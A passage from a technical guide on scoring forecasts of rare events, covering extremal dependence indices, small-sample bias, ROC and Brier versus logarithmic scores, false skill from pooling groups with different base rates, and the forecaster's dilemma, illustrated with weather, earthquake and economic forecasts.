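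Easy cases also inflate both indices. If Finley had made ten times as many correct forecasts of "no tornado", for instance by including winter days, his EDI would have risen from 0.72 to 0.82. Base-rate independence doesn't prevent this, because the added non-events are easier to forecast than the old ones.

### Recalibrate before measuring the limit

Ferro and Stephenson advise using these indices only after recalibrating the forecasts so that the number of alarms equals the number of events at every threshold. Without this step, the limit depends partly on how the frequency bias changes as events become rarer. For example, a guesser who raises the alarm at random in 10% of cases always has a hit rate of 10%, so the guesser's EDS is 0.50 for a one-in-a-thousand event and rises towards 1 as events become rarer. If the guesser raised only as many alarms as there were events, the EDS would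 be 0.

The scorer should also publish the frequency bias of the raw forecasts, as with any matched score. At Eskdalemuir the raw forecasts predicted about 20% too many events at low thresholds and about 10% too few above 4 mm. *PARDIG* (2026), a paper on estimating rainfall from satellites, plots SEDI and frequency bias at thresholds up to 25 mm an hour. The frequency bias of ERA5 and HRES, two of the products it uses for comparison, drops quickly towards zero above 5 mm an hour. A low SEDI calculated from raw amounts like these could mean that a product puts heavy rain in the wrong places, or only that its amounts are too small.

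Recalibration needs forecasts on a graded scale. Finley marked districts only as favourable or unfavourable, so his scores above describe the alarms he issued and give little indication of how his skill would change for rarer tornadoes. Weather services also issue tornado warnings that people must use as issued. For forecasts like these, the two counts used to calculate each rate are more informative than an estimate of λ.

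### Small samples

These scores need far more data than you would guess from their formulas. Hogan and colleagues calculated the expected score of a random forecaster that raises, on average, as many alarms as there are events, given 1,000 cases and a base rate of 2%. It should be 0, but it was about −0.5 on both SEDS and the odds ratio skill score, (ad − bc)/(ad + bc). It came within 0.01 of 0 only with more than 25,000 cases.

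The logarithm causes the trouble in SEDS. With 20 events and a 2% chance of an alarm on each, the guesser has no hits about two times in three, and SEDS then takes its lowest value, −1. One hit in 20 alarms gives only 0.13. The positive scores are too small to offset the −1s. EDI and SEDI also contain logarithms of the counts, and SEDI is undefined whenever any cell is empty, as when a forecaster catches all five events in a season and so has no misses.

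Hogan and colleagues found that the fault becomes negligible once a guesser could expect about ten hits. For forecasts without frequency bias, this takes 10/s events:

| Base rate | Cases needed | Events among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000 | 200 |
| 2% | 25,000 | 500 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

Few archives of rare events are this large. The Eskdalemuir series passes the test only down to a base rate of about 4%, and a guesser with Finley's totals could expect 1.8 hits. This matters little for Finley, because a guesser with his totals would have about a 6 in 10^29 chance of doing as well as he did. Rescaling SEDS so that guessers average zero, by the method in the previous section, raises his score from 0.59 to 0.65. The problem is worse when a manager scores a slightly skilled forecaster every month, because the average of the monthly scores could be negative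 even though the forecaster beats chance.

Sampling error is a separate problem, and it affects good forecasters too. For 6,266 cases and an EDS of 0.65, Ferro and Stephenson's formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.10 at a base rate of 1% (63 events). At 0.1% (six events), the interval widens to about ±0.29, and its lower end nearly reaches the value for persistence.

### The area under the ROC curve

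When forecasts come as probabilities or as a set of model runs, the scorer can also plot a relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible decision threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. The ROC skill score rescales this area so that guessing scores 0 and perfect ordering scores 1.

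Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts*, compared 17 measures on forecasts of very wet and very warm days in 2020. They chose the ROC skill score as their main measure because it does not depend on the base rate and works for both single forecasts and ensembles, and they describe it as relatively insensitive to rarity. Some of their results for forecasts of wet days five days ahead show the effect of raising the threshold from the 80th to the 99th percentile.

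| System and score | 80th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 50-run ensemble, ROC skill score | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| HRES, ROC skill score | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| GraphCast, ROC skill score | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| GraphCast, SEDI | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| GraphCast, SEDS | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GraphCast, odds ratio skill score | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The ensemble's score is stable, but the score of HRES, a single forecast, nearly halves. A yes-or-no forecast gives only one point on the ROC curve. Joining that point to the corners gives an area of (1 + H − F)/2. The ROC skill score is then H − F, which is the Peirce score, so it degenerates in the same way. The ensemble's curve can have up to 50 points, so part of its large lead over HRES comes from giving probabilities rather than a yes or no.

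Zhao and colleagues reject SEDS and the odds ratio skill score because neither falls as events become rarer, although rarer events are often harder to predict. This objection is fair for the odds ratio skill score, which usually approaches 1 for any forecaster who beats chance, but weak for SEDS, which is meant to stay constant if hits keep declining at the same rate. The fall in GraphCast's SEDI is hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues applied the observed thresholds to the raw forecasts, so the score includes any error in the forecast amount of rain.

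Even for ensembles, the ROC area can be high when a very large share of alarms are false. As the first section showed, Finley's hit rate and false-alarm rate give the same point on the ROC curve whether 10% or 98% of alarms are false, a share that depends on the base rate. Much of the area also comes from decision thresholds that nobody would use. For a one-in-a-thousand event, at least 99% of alarms are false wherever the false-alarm rate exceeds 10%, which is nine tenths of the graph's width. Zhao and colleagues warn that GraphCast detected more wet extremes but also produced more false alarms, and they recommend using several measures together.

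An ensemble can also give only a limited number of distinct probabilities. With 50 runs, the lowest forecast above zero is 2%. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson estimate that about half of the ROC curve is missing when the event's base rate is also 2% and the forecasts are close to calibrated. Scorers either draw a straight line across the gap or fit a smooth curve based on two normal distributions. For rain above 50 mm in a day, the forecast probability of exceeding 20 mm scored better than the probability of exceeding 50 mm with the straight line, but slightly worse with the fitted curve. The straight line describes what users can get from the 50 runs, while the fitted curve estimates what a much larger ensemble might achieve. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson suggest filling part of the gap by using the ensemble's average rainfall to rank the days on which no run exceeds the threshold.

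### Choosing a score

Before choosing a score, the scorer should publish the four counts, both thresholds and the frequency bias, and calculate the number of hits expected from guessing, (a + b)(a + c)/n. The choice depends mainly on the base rate and the number of events. The 5% line below is the conventional limit for rare events, and the minimum of ten events is a rule of thumb. Even with ten events, the hit rate is uncertain, since five hits give a 95% interval from about 19% to 81%.

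| Situation | Score | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten events, at any base rate | None; list the cases | The probability that a guesser with the same totals would get as many hits |
| Base rate of 5% or more | Peirce or Heidke, or fixed penalties if the harms are known | Hit rate and share of alarms that were false |
| Base rate below 5%, one event threshold | The same scores, to rank systems at that threshold only | The same two rates, with intervals |
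| Base rate below 5%, several event thresholds, ten or more chance hits at each | EDI or SEDI after recalibration | Frequency bias of the raw forecasts |
| As above, but fewer than ten chance hits at some thresholds | EDI or SEDI only where skill is already clear, with intervals; otherwise a lower event threshold or a longer record | The number of events at each threshold |
| Probabilities or ensembles | ROC skill score, for how well the system separates events from non-events | Share of alarms that were false at the decision threshold in use |

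*Hapi* (2026), which presents a river-forecasting model of the same name, follows much of this pattern. It uses F1 to compare models at one flood level and SEDI to compare performance across levels, and it reports the hit rate and the share of alarms that were correct separately. Three days ahead, the model's SEDI fell from 0.931 for floods expected every 1.5 years to 0.724 for those expected once a century. One day ahead, persistence had the higher SEDI for the three rarest kinds of flood, although a larger share of Hapi's alarms were correct. A flood agency for which false alarms are a serious problem might still prefer Hapi for those forecasts.

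SEDI can fall even when hits decline at a constant rate, because the index can approach its limit slowly from above. This happens in the idealised Eskdalemuir table at the start of this section, where SEDI falls from 0.77 to 0.70 and then 0.67.

A scorer can estimate κ and δ from less extreme cases and extend the curve to events rarer than any in the record. CAWCR describes a method for this that Ferro published in 2007. The scorer picks a starting base rate, fits the two constants to the cases in which both the forecast and the observation exceed the thresholds for that rate, and calculates the expected table for any smaller base rate. A higher starting rate brings in more data but includes ordinary weather, where the formula may not hold. The result describes perfectly calibrated forecasts. It also assumes that the worst storms develop in much the same way as less severe ones, and the scorer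 has to judge from the physics whether they do.

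## Combine groups that have different base rates

Finley's table pools 18 districts and three months. Gilbert's correction assumes that every alarm has the same chance of a lucky hit, 51 in 2,803. But tornadoes are more common in some districts and months than in others, so a guesser who put more alarms in those districts and months would beat that figure without looking at a weather map. Some of Finley's surplus of 26.2 hits may have come from this, but we can't tell how much from the pooled totals.

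Hamill and Juras (2006) showed in *Measuring forecast skill* that this problem affects many common scores, including those that correct for chance. Hamill had encountered it in his own work, when a ROC curve made wind forecasts for five days ahead look much better than experience suggested.

### Two islands with no forecasters

Their example is a planet covered by ocean except for two small islands. Forecasters there know only the usual range of temperatures on each island. Suppose that daily temperatures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of +1 on the first island and −1 on the second. Each forecast is a random draw from the island's distribution, independent of that day's weather. The event is a temperature above zero, which happens on 84% of days on the first island and 16% on the second. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 days on each island.

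| | Island 1 | Island 2 | Both islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 7,078 | 252 | 7,330 |
| False alarms | 1,335 | 1,335 | 2,670 |
| Misses | 1,335 | 1,335 | 2,670 |
| Correct negatives | 252 | 7,078 | 7,330 |
| Hits expected by chance | 7,078 | 252 | 5,000 |
| Gilbert score | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Peirce score | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

On each island, alarms are no more likely on warm days than on cold ones, so the forecasts get exactly as many hits as guessing would. The pooled table contains 10,000 alarms and 10,000 events in 20,000 days, so the usual formula gives 5,000 hits by chance, and the forecasts appear to have 2,330 more than that. The surplus arises because 84% of the alarms are on the island that has 84% of the events.

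More generally, the surplus in a pooled table, as a share of all cases, is the average surplus within the groups plus the covariance between the groups' base rates and their alarm rates. For two groups of equal size, with base rates s₁ and s₂ and alarm rates q₁ and q₂, the covariance is

(s₁ − s₂)(q₁ − q₂)/4.

On the islands this is 0.6826²/4, or 0.1165, which is 2,330 of the 20,000 days. It is zero if the groups have equal base rates or equal alarm rates. It is negative if the forecaster raises more alarms where events are rarer, and pooling then hides real skill.

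Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island and moved the two means steadily apart. The scores rose even though the forecasts were still random. With means of +2 and −2, the expected Gilbert score is 0.84 and the Peirce score is 0.91.

Pooling can create apparent skill even when the score doesn't depend on the base rate. Two such scores are the Peirce score, which is 0.47 for these forecasts, and the odds ratio, which is 1 on each island but 7.5 in the pooled table. Göber, Wilson and colleagues (2004), in *Fairplay in the verification of operational quantitative precipitation forecasts*, recommended the odds ratio for comparing regions and years, because a fair comparison should leave out the accuracy that users get "for free" from knowing the climate. They point out that forecasters get little credit for predicting a dry day in Southern California. Their recommendation makes sense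 when the scorer calculates a separate odds ratio for each region, but not when the scorer pools the regions first.

### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox is a pattern that appears when groups are combined but is absent, or reversed, within each group. Hamill and Juras had described false skill as an example of it in a conference abstract, *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics* (2006). In their paper they quote the statistician William Cochran's 1954 rule that two-by-two tables can be added together only if the probability of the event can be assumed to be the same in all of them.

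Pooling can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose a second forecaster has real skill, with a Peirce score of 0.40 on each island, but ignores climate and raises the alarm on half of the days everywhere. This forecaster's pooled Peirce score is only 0.21, while the forecaster who draws temperatures at random gets 0.47.

A defender of pooling could reply that the pooled score is correct but uses a different reference, a guesser who doesn't know which island the forecast is for. In slides on their paper, Hamill and Juras accept that scorers can calculate it this way but say scorers shouldn't, because readers will draw the wrong conclusions and real differences in skill become harder to see. The reply has some force if the groups' base rates are unknown, since working out that one island is warmer would then take skill. But in weather forecasting anyone can look up the base rates,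 so the reply has little force there.

The second half of their answer is easy to check with Peirce's two witnesses. Suppose an infallible witness answers a share i of the questions on each island, and a guesser who knows the island's base rate answers the rest. The Peirce score is i on each island, but 0.47 + 0.53i in the pooled table. Doubling i from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the pooled score only from 0.57 to 0.68. With means of +2 and −2, the pooled score would rise only from 0.93 to 0.95, and most readers would think the forecasters with i = 0.2 and i = 0.4 were equally good.

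### Groups that dominate the total

Pooling also gives some groups more weight than others. In a second example by Hamill and Juras, both islands have a mean temperature of zero and the event is a temperature above 2. Forecasts for the first island are again random, while those for the second correlate at 0.9 with the actual temperature.

When both islands have a standard deviation of 1, the event happens on 2–3% of days on each island. The Gilbert score is about 0 for the first island, 0.42 for the second and 0.19 for the pooled table, so the islands count about equally. When the second island's standard deviation is 3, the event happens there on 26% of days. The second island's score rises from 0.42 to 0.53, while the pooled score rises from 0.19 to 0.50 because nearly all of the hits now come from the second island. A reader who saw only the pooled score could not tell that half of the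 forecasts were no better than chance.

If the first island had the good forecasts instead, pooling would understate the average skill. In Hamill and Juras's experience, pooling more often overstates it.

They then tested real forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in 24 hours, one to two days ahead. The forecasts covered the contiguous United States, on a grid of about 32 km, for every January and February from 1979 to 2003. With all grid points in one table, the Gilbert score was about 0.415. They then sorted the grid points into six classes by how often such rain fell there, scored each class separately and averaged the scores, weighting each class by its number of points. The average was about 0.28, so pooling had raised the score by nearly half. Using more than six classes made little difference.

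Only some of that gap is false skill. The scores were highest in the south-east and along the west coast, where heavy rain is common, and lowest in the north-western Great Plains, where it is rare. Pooling counts the difference in climate between regions as forecast skill, and it also gives the wet regions more weight. But the Gilbert score tends to be lower where events are rarer, as at Eskdalemuir in the previous section, so 0.28 depends partly on how many dry grid points the map contains and isn't the "true" skill either. The test still shows that the choice of method matters a great deal for ordinary forecasts.

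### Three remedies

A scorer can score each group separately and average the results, compare each case with a reference for its own group, or redefine the event by each group's own percentile. The table applies each remedy to the second example, with standard deviations of 1 and 3.

| Method | Gilbert score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled table | 0.50 | Credits knowledge of the groups and favours groups with more events |
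| Expected hits calculated for each island, then added | 0.45 | Still favours groups with more events |
| Average of the two islands' scores | 0.27 | Unstable when groups are small |
| Event defined as the warmest 2.3% of days on each island | About 0.2 | Compares a temperature of 2 with a temperature of 6 |

An average score measures how good the forecasts are for a typical place. The scorer has to decide what "typical" means, because weighting by the number of cases lets a large group dominate. Rodwell and three co-authors faced this problem with European weather stations, which are much denser in some countries than in others. In *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction* (2010), they give each station less weight the more neighbours it has, so that each part of the map counts about equally.

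Small groups are the main difficulty with averaging. If an event has a base rate of 5%, a group of 30 cases has a 21% chance of containing no events, and the Peirce score is then undefined. If the scorer drops such groups, their false alarms are not counted. Even when every group has a score, one or two extreme values can dominate the average. Sorting places into a few classes with similar base rates, as Hamill and Juras did, keeps the groups large. The classes should come from a long record where possible, since a place that happened to have a wet month during a short test period may be put in the wrong class.

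A group-specific reference keeps all cases in one calculation. For yes-or-no forecasts, the scorer calculates (a + b)(a + c)/n for each group and adds the results. On the original two islands this gives 7,330 hits by chance instead of 5,000, and the apparent skill disappears. For probabilities, the scorer compares the forecaster's Brier score with that of someone who always states the local base rate. Groups with base rates closer to 50% still count for more in the total, and a place with a base rate of 50% has about 250 times the weight of one with a base rate of 0.1%. This weighting is reasonable for measuring how much uncertainty the forecasts remove overall, but it makes the total a poor guide to performance in the dry places.

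The groups can be very narrow if the archive is long enough. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017), a study of northern tropical Africa, builds its reference from up to 30 years of observations for the same place and time of year. It includes the two days on either side of each date, which gives five times as much data, and justifies this by arguing that neighbouring days have almost the same climate. *A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area modelling for data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2025) uses a separate average for each grid point, day of the year and time of day, taken from 1985 to 2019. It leaves out 2020 to keep the averages independent of the test period.

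This independence matters because a base rate calculated from the test cases fits them better than any advance estimate. With ten independent cases in each group, a forecaster who always stated the true base rate would have about 11% more squared error than that reference, and would appear to have negative skill. With 100 cases per group, the bias shrinks to about 1%.

### What a local percentile hides

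Defining the event by a local percentile makes the base rate the same everywhere, so a scorer can pool cases from different places without creating false skill. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare Pangu-Weather with HRES at European weather stations, with a separate threshold for each station and matched percentiles. In six-day forecasts, Pangu-Weather was better at identifying unusually warm summer days, and the differences were statistically significant between the 75th and 90th percentiles. The two were about equal on unusually cold winter nights.

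Local thresholds also reflect what people are used to. Stewart, Hemingway and Sharpe (2017), in *Categorical Verification of Site-Specific Weather Events Using Local Climatologies*, point out that people in the Scottish Highlands may barely notice −5 °C, while the same temperature is likely to have a significant impact in Cornwall.

But the same percentile can describe events of very different severity. Rodwell and colleagues divide wet days at each station so that "light" rain is twice as common as "heavy" rain. The threshold for heavy rain is between 3 and 10 mm a day in most of Europe, and higher in mountains such as the Alps. A forecaster therefore gets credit for predicting "heavy" rain in one place when the same amount would count as "light" in another, and they acknowledge that their heavy category includes moderate events. They also leave out any station where more than 85% of days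 in the month are dry, because scores there are too unstable. On one August day, this removed southern Spain, northern Africa and Turkey from the map.

A local percentile works well for testing whether a system can recognise what is unusual for each place. To test whether it can warn of 50 mm of rain, the scorer should keep the absolute threshold and use one of the other two remedies. The percentile also has to account for the season. With a single threshold for the whole year, most hot days fall in summer, and a forecaster gains credit for knowing the month.

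### Score someone who knows only the base rates

Hamill and Juras advise checking, before using any score, that it gives forecasts based only on climate the value expected for no skill. The simplest way is to shuffle the forecasts among the cases within each group, which keeps the group's number of alarms but removes any link between alarms and events within the group. The scorer repeats the shuffle many times, calculates the pooled score each time and averages the results. If the average is well above zero, pooling has created false skill.

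On the two islands, the shuffled forecasts average 0.47 on the Peirce score. A forecaster with a pooled score of 0.68 beats them by 0.21, out of a possible 0.53. Dividing 0.21 by 0.53 gives 0.40, which in this case is exactly the forecaster's score on each island.

Someone who knows only the base rates can score higher than the shuffled forecasts. A person who always said "yes" on the first island and "no" on the second would get a pooled Peirce score of 0.68, the same as the forecaster with real skill on both islands, and would be right equally often. The scorer should therefore report the forecaster's margin over both the shuffled forecasts and the best constant answer for each group. The margin over the shuffled forecasts measures whether the forecaster can tell one day from another, while the margin over the constant answers measures whether the forecasts are useful, under the chosen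 score, to someone who already knows the base rates. The same check works for any set of cases from mixed sources, including the AI forecasting questions in a later section.

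## Score probabilities, and judge forecasters who called a rare event

A forecaster who states a probability lets each user choose a decision threshold. The scorer then has to compare a probability such as 2% with an event that either happened or didn't. The two usual scores are both proper, meaning that forecasters expect the best score when they state the probability they believe, but neither score can also be equitable.

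Let p be the forecast probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For each forecast, the Brier score gives a penalty of

(p − x)²,

and the logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The scorer averages the penalties over all cases, and lower is better. The Brier skill score puts the average Brier penalty into the general skill-score formula from earlier, with a reference forecast in place of the guesser and 0 as the best score:

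Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the reference).

The reference is usually someone who always states the base rate s, whose Brier score is s(1 − s).

If the true probability is q, the expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Even a perfectly informed forecaster incurs the first term, because the outcome is uncertain. The second term is the loss from misstating the probability. For a 1% event, the first term is 0.0099. Forecasts of 0% and 2% are both wrong by 0.01, so each adds a loss of 0.0001, about 1% of the first term. The logarithmic score treats these two forecasts very differently.

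| Forecast for a 1% event | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

Under the Brier score, forecasting 0% for an event with a 1% chance adds a sixteenth as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 5%. The logarithmic score penalizes the 0% forecast more than any other mistake, because the forecaster's average penalty becomes infinite if such an event happens even once.

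### Which users each score serves

The difference follows from the fixed penalties of Taggart and colleagues, described earlier. For a user who acts at a probability of t, the penalty is 1 − t for a miss and t for a false alarm. Averaging this penalty over all values of t from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each, gives half the Brier score. Weighting each t by 1/[t(1 − t)] instead gives the logarithmic score. A forecast of 0% for an event with a 1% probability would mislead only users who act at probabilities below 1%, and the Brier score gives those users only 1% of the total weight. The logarithmic score gives users who act between 0.1% and 1% almost as much weight as those who act between 1% and 10%.

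The Brier score therefore suits events for which nobody would act on a chance of less than a few per cent. If people would act on much smaller chances, as with a dam failure or an AI catastrophe, the logarithmic score is more suitable. But it can let one outcome decide the result. A forecaster who gives 0.01% to an event that happens gets a penalty of 9.2, about the total an honest forecaster could expect from 160 separate events given a 1% chance each. Scorers should therefore announce a lowest permitted probability in advance. A floor of 0.1% caps the penalty for a miss at 6.9, but it also hides any difference between forecasts below that level.

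Skill scores for rare events also look lower under the Brier score than under the logarithmic score. Suppose an event happens on 1% of days, and a forecaster correctly gives it a 10% chance on a tenth of the days and 0% on the rest. The same skill formula gives 0.09 with the Brier score and 0.42 with the logarithmic score.

### Earthquakes at one in a thousand

Earthquake forecasters divide a region into cells and give each a probability of at least one earthquake in a stated period. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) calculates how often a score would identify the better of two such forecasts. In the simplest case, 10,000 cells have equal probabilities. One forecast gives every cell 0.1%, and the other gives a third of that. The scorer prefers a forecast only if the confidence interval for the difference in score excludes zero.

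| True probability | Score | No preference | Prefers the true forecast | Prefers the wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Logarithmic | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Gambling score, against a reference | 67% | Under 0.01% | 33% |
| 0.033% | Brier | 85% | 15% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.033% | Logarithmic | 85% | 15% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.033% | Gambling score, against a reference | 0.7% | 99% | Under 0.01% |

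With 10,000 cells and a threefold difference between the forecasts, the two proper scores usually don't show which forecast is better. They rarely favor the wrong one, provided the scorer uses the interval. When all cells have the same probability, the forecast closer to the observed frequency gets the better Brier score. Here that is the 0.1% forecast if seven or more cells have an earthquake. If 0.1% is correct, there is a 13% chance that fewer than seven cells have an earthquake, and a scorer who compared only the average scores would then pick the wrong forecast.

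By the same method, a test would need about 60,000 cells, with about 60 earthquakes among them, for the correct 0.1% forecast to get the better Brier score four times in five. With the logarithmic score, it would need about 40,000, because that score penalises the forecast that is too low more heavily. These figures assume that cells are independent. Earthquakes cluster, so a real test would probably need more.

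The third score in the table is the parimutuel gambling score, which the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability has used in its forecasting experiments. Each forecaster stakes the stated probability on an earthquake and the remainder on no earthquake, and those who staked more on the actual outcome profit at the others' expense. If p̄ is the average forecast and q the true probability, a forecaster who states p can expect to win

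(p − p̄)(q − p̄) / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

When the average is too high, both brackets are negative for any forecaster below it, so expected winnings grow as p falls. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and three forecasters say 0%, 0.1% and 0.5%, for an average of 0.2%. The forecaster who says 0% can expect to win twice as much as the one who correctly says 0.1%. When the average is too low, the score rewards forecasters for overstating the probability.

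Serafini and colleagues prove that the score is proper only when two forecasts compete directly. A scorer can misuse it by scoring each forecast against a common reference and comparing the results. In the table, the reference of 0.5% is too high, so the lower forecast does better whether or not it is right. Neither proper score has this fault, because each forecast's penalty depends only on that forecast and the outcome.

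### The forecaster's dilemma

Serafini and colleagues chose one in a thousand because seismologists had estimated a similar probability of a strong earthquake around L'Aquila, Italy, just before the April 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 and upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

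If only the day of an earthquake is scored, an honest forecast of one in a thousand gets a Brier penalty of 0.998, close to the worst possible score of 1, while someone who predicted an earthquake every day gets a perfect 0. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). If people check forecasts only after a disaster, the best strategy is always to predict disaster. For yes-or-no forecasts, checking only then amounts to using the hit rate alone, because false alarms all fall in the cases nobody checks.

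The same happens with forecasts of amounts. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance is predictable, and the rest is noise. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part of each outcome, the "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but always adds 2.5 to the forecast. The next subsection explains the last column.

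| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted score, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

The extremist has ten times the perfect forecaster's squared error overall but the smallest error on the highest outcomes. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.1, and most were that high partly because of noise, which nobody could have predicted. The perfect forecasts for those outcomes average only about 0.7, which looks far too low even though each was the best available forecast. When the predictable part of the outcome is large enough, the perfect forecaster has the smallest error on the extremes too, so the dilemma is worst where events are hard to predict.

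Sorting cases by outcome can make a good forecast look biased, even if the scorer keeps every case. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, whose manager wants to know whether the forecast was to blame. Among the days with the highest demand, even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low. Sorting by forecast avoids this problem. The manager can take all the days with a forecast of 200 punnets and check whether demand averaged 200.

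Some evaluators of weather models have tried to avoid the dilemma by scoring only cases in which either the forecast or the outcome was extreme. Zhang and colleagues did this as one of their checks on record-breaking weather. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, point out that this method doesn't work, citing a 2021 proof by Taggart. To see why, suppose that temperatures above 40 °C count as extreme and a forecaster expects 35 °C. A forecast of 40 °C or less is scored only if the temperature exceeds 40 °C, so a forecaster who says 40 °C instead of 35 °C isn't penalized on milder days and has a smaller error on hotter ones.

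### Weight the thresholds, not the outcomes

The repair starts with a score for a full probability distribution. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below z, and let 1{y ≤ z} be 1 if the actual outcome y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

At each z, the bracket contains the error of a probability forecast for one yes-or-no question, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible event threshold. The threshold-weighted version puts a weight on each threshold:

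twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

To concentrate on heavy rain, the scorer might set w(z) to 1 for thresholds above 50 mm and 0 for those below. The weight depends on the threshold, not on how much rain fell, so dry days still count and the score remains proper. Multiplying the whole score by a weight that depends on the outcome would make it improper. According to Lerch and colleagues, forecasters would then score best by reporting their true distribution multiplied by the weight and rescaled.

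Suppose three model runs give 20, 40 and 80 mm of rain. The forecast chance of exceeding any threshold between 50 and 80 mm is then one in three. An alarmist forecasts 80 mm with certainty.

| | Forecast of 20, 40 or 80 mm | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty if less than 50 mm falls | 3.3 | 30 |
| Penalty if 80 mm falls | 13.3 | 0 |
| Expected penalty if the chance of 80 mm is one in three | 6.7 | 20 |

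A scorer who looked only at the days with 80 mm would prefer the alarmist. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, however, the threshold-weighted score ranks the extremist last by a wide margin.

But it barely separates the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one (0.018 and 0.019), whereas the ordinary CRPS separates them clearly (0.46 and 0.57). A weight of zero below the threshold discards information about how the forecasts differ on ordinary cases. Lerch and colleagues tested whether weighted scores were better at identifying the correct one of two distributions that differed mainly in how often they produced extremes. They generally weren't, and for thresholds far out in the tail the unweighted logarithmic score was much more likely to identify the correct distribution. The setup favoured the unweighted score, because one of the two distributions was exactly true, and in that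 situation a test based on the unweighted likelihoods is provably the most powerful possible.

Two imperfect forecasters may have different strengths. Loveday and Hertneky describe an earlier comparison of temperature forecasts from meteorologists and an automated system. The two did not differ significantly in ordinary squared error, but a threshold-weighted version showed that the meteorologists were better at forecasting extremes. Scorers can report both kinds of score, and a weight that rises smoothly towards the threshold keeps more of the information.

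Loveday and Hertneky used the weighted CRPS to compare two models' forecasts of six-hour rainfall at weather stations across the contiguous United States. One was GraphCast, an AI model with a grid of about 25 km, and the other was HRRR, a physics-based American model with a 3 km grid. They used 973 forecast runs from January 2022 to August 2024 and set the thresholds for extreme rainfall at each station's 99th and 99.9th percentiles.

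Both models issue a single value for each grid point. To turn these into probabilities, Loveday and Hertneky treated all the values in a square around a station as equally likely outcomes there. This also reduces the double penalty described earlier. With squares of equal size, HRRR forecast extreme rainfall better than GraphCast only at short lead times. But the ranking depended on the size of the square, and widening it changed HRRR's scores for extremes more than GraphCast's. Scoring single grid points would therefore test HRRR differently from how most meteorologists would use it.

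### Economists who called the extremes

In the studies above, the scorer sets the threshold for an extreme event using the weather or a distribution. A scorer can also set it relative to what other forecasters expected, so that correctly predicting an extreme event means being right when most other forecasters were wrong.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, applied this kind of threshold to the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. According to Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, the study used predictions that about 50 economists made every six months, from July 2002 to July 2005, about quantities such as inflation and unemployment. An outcome or forecast counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. Denrell and Fang compared how often each economist had correctly predicted an extreme outcome with that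 economist's accuracy on all forecasts.

Economists who were better at calling extremes tended to be worse forecasters overall. The correlation between success on extremes and average forecast error was 0.53, according to a critic of the study writing on the investment website Daily Speculations. The analyst with the highest number and proportion of accurate extreme forecasts "had, by far, the worst forecasting record". One of the economists in the survey, Sung Won Sohn, came first for 2005 after predicting higher inflation than his colleagues. He credited a visit to a jeans manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rankings, he had placed 43rd and 49th out of 55.

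Denrell and Fang derive the result from a formal model and report two laboratory experiments consistent with it. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises the explanation, which is that people who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts. Some of those forecasts come true, and the rest worsen their overall record.

### Does the cut-off matter?

The reports by Keohane and the critic give results only for the 20% threshold. A percentage is an odd measure for such a survey, because many of the extreme forecasts will be for quantities whose average forecast is close to zero. If the average forecast for inflation is 1%, a forecast of 1.3% is extreme, but if the average for unemployment is 5%, a forecast of 5.9% is not.

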